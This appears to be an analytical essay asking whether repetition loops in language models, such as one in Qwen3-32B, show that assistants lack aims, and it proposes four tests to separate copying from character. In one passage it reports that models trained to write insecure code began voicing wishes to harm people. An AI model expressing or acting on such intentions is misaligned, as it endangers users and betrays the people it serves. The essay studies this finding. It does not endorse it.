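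Unless it was just a stock phrase, the remark shows that the network responded to the repetition. That would take only a modest ability, since people often comment when a text repeats itself and a network can learn to do the same. The text that followed is more informative, because the repetition continued. Anyone who relied on the model's promise to list the titles correctly would have wrongly predicted a corrected list.

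Dennett makes a similar point about people. When someone holds contradictory beliefs or seems to deceive themselves, the intentional stance no longer gives clear answers, and he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. If others can't predict someone's behaviour well enough from reasons, they may start to predict it from patterns of response instead. The comparison with compulsion therefore allows for an agent that loops, but it doesn't make the agent's aims a good basis for predicting the loop.

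Marks and colleagues use an example from fiction to discuss strange output. Suppose a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know any better, or may have some other purpose, such as sending the reader a coded message. Marks and colleagues argue that only the last case would conflict with their view, and that most of an assistant's odd mistakes are of the first two kinds.

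On this view, a distressed loop might be the network's portrayal of a breakdown, a failure to write anything better, or a portrayal that turns into a failure. Marks and colleagues discuss a related case in which users ask an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and the output eventually turns into text that resembles the training data. They conclude that the Assistant has broken down and that the network is no longer writing in the Assistant's voice.

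This flexibility makes the persona view hard to test on loops. If human-like repetition counts as portrayal and any other repetition counts as faulty execution, almost no loop could be evidence against the view. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike any person or fictional character would count against their view. To test the view with loops, researchers would have to decide in advance which ones a character could plausibly produce.

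### Why a loop doesn't rule out an agent

Writing the same sentence 200 times does not show that a model was never an agent, because describing a system by its aims can work in some situations and fail in others. If a chess program freezes in one rare position, its goals are still the best way to predict its moves in all the others.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a picture to explain how a pattern can survive exceptions. The picture has 900 dots that form black and white bars, except that some dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions, at about 10 bits each, takes only about 90 bits plus a short rule. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, so the bars are real despite the errors. If half the dots were wrong at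 random, listing the exceptions would take far more than 900 bits, and describing the bars would no longer help.

If 1% of an assistant's answers loop, a description of its character may still be the shortest way to predict the other 99%. Training results give this some support. Marks and colleagues report that networks trained to write insecure code also began expressing wishes to harm people. This makes sense if the training changed the Assistant's character, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The same explanation predicts that the effect would disappear when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, and it did. A simple rule about copying text would not have predicted either result.

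An essay narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) argues that the personas of recent assistants seem less coherent than those of older ones, with more sudden turns such as "wait". If so, an assistant's aims may predict its behavior less well than they used to, even outside loops.

Copying is the better explanation of text inside a loop because it gives a shorter description. Suppose a 14-token sentence repeats 200 times and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits to specify. Writing out all 2,800 tokens takes about 47,600 bits, while giving the sentence once and the number of copies takes about 250. Adding that the character is in despair makes the description longer without predicting any more tokens.

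Keeling and Street use similar reasoning about a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Attributing beliefs and desires to the queen and the bard predicts much of the game. But Keeling and Street deny that the characters have minds, because the players' two minds explain the game more simply than four would. In a verbatim loop, the copying rule is the simpler explanation. That rule predicts almost nothing in an ordinary conversation, so a loop can't settle whether the character is real in that setting.

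### Four checks on one transcript

Qwen3-32B's "I'm at a loss" loop is a good example for testing these ideas because the model's weights are public and Duan and colleagues published both the prompt and the repeated passage. The following is a thought exercise, and the outcomes in the table are predictions.

| Check | If copying sustains the loop | If the character's state sustains it |
|---|---|---|
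| Resample from the same text | Few loops before the first copy, many after several | About as many loops from either point |
| Swap in neutral words | Another copy stays about as likely | Another copy becomes much less likely |
| Track the probability in each cycle | Rises with every copy, whatever the words | Rises mainly for the distressed words |
| Predict the next line from an aim | Aims do worse than "copy the last passage" | Aims do at least as well |

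#### Resample from the same text

Researchers would cut the output just before "I'm at a loss" first appears and generate, say, 50 continuations at each of several temperatures. They would then do the same from a point after five copies of the phrase. If none of the 50 continuations at a given temperature looped, the true rate of looping would probably be below 6%.

It also helps to read the continuations from the early cut. If their wording differs but the model rejects the finding of two solutions in nearly all of them, then "it believes there is only one" describes what they have in common. Sampling again may not help a stuck model, though. In a similar test by Pipis and colleagues, the student model rarely found the key idea.

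#### Swap in neutral words

Next, researchers would replace every copy of the passage with a neutral one of the same length, perhaps about boats in a harbour, and measure how likely the model is to produce another copy. The neutral passage would need to be about as probable as the original at its first appearance, because sentences that are more probable at first also reach higher probabilities when repeated.

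Another version would reword each copy but keep its meaning. This should weaken the loop if it depends on exact copying, whereas the model should keep returning to the same complaint if the loop depends on a state such as despair. The results on random strings suggest that neutral words would also sustain a loop, but they don't show whether distressed words would sustain it more strongly.

#### Track the probability in each cycle

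Researchers would check this by feeding the transcript back into the network and recording the probability of every token in each repetition, especially the least probable one.

To distinguish despair from copying, researchers would have to compare the original passage with the neutral one, cycle by cycle. A jump in the probabilities at the start of exact repetition wouldn't be enough by itself.

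#### Ask whether any aim predicts the next line

The last check compares two forecasters. One knows only that the assistant wants to solve the puzzle and believes the puzzle has a single solution, while the other uses the rule "copy the last passage". Each assigns a probability *p* to the passage that actually comes next and receives a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits.

Before the first copy, the copying rule has nothing to copy, while the forecaster who relies on aims may correctly expect the model to reject its two solutions and resume the search. After several copies, the copying rule might give the next copy a probability of 99%, which incurs a penalty of about 0.015 bits if the copy appears. The forecaster would expect an answer or a new approach, and might give an exact repeat a probability of 1 in 1,000, which incurs about 10 bits. Over 20 more copies, the penalties would total about 0.3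 bits for the rule and 200 bits for the forecaster. The forecaster could predict later copies as well as the rule does by attributing to the model a desire to repeat the passage, but only in the sense that a lectern can be said to desire to stay put.

A further test would vary the supposed belief directly. Researchers would insert the sentence "This puzzle may have more than one solution" either before the first copy or after the twentieth. As a control, they would insert an irrelevant sentence of the same length at the same points. If the belief helps explain how the loop starts, the informative sentence should prevent more loops than the irrelevant one when inserted before the first copy. If only copying sustains the loop later, both sentences should interrupt it about equally often when inserted after the twentieth.
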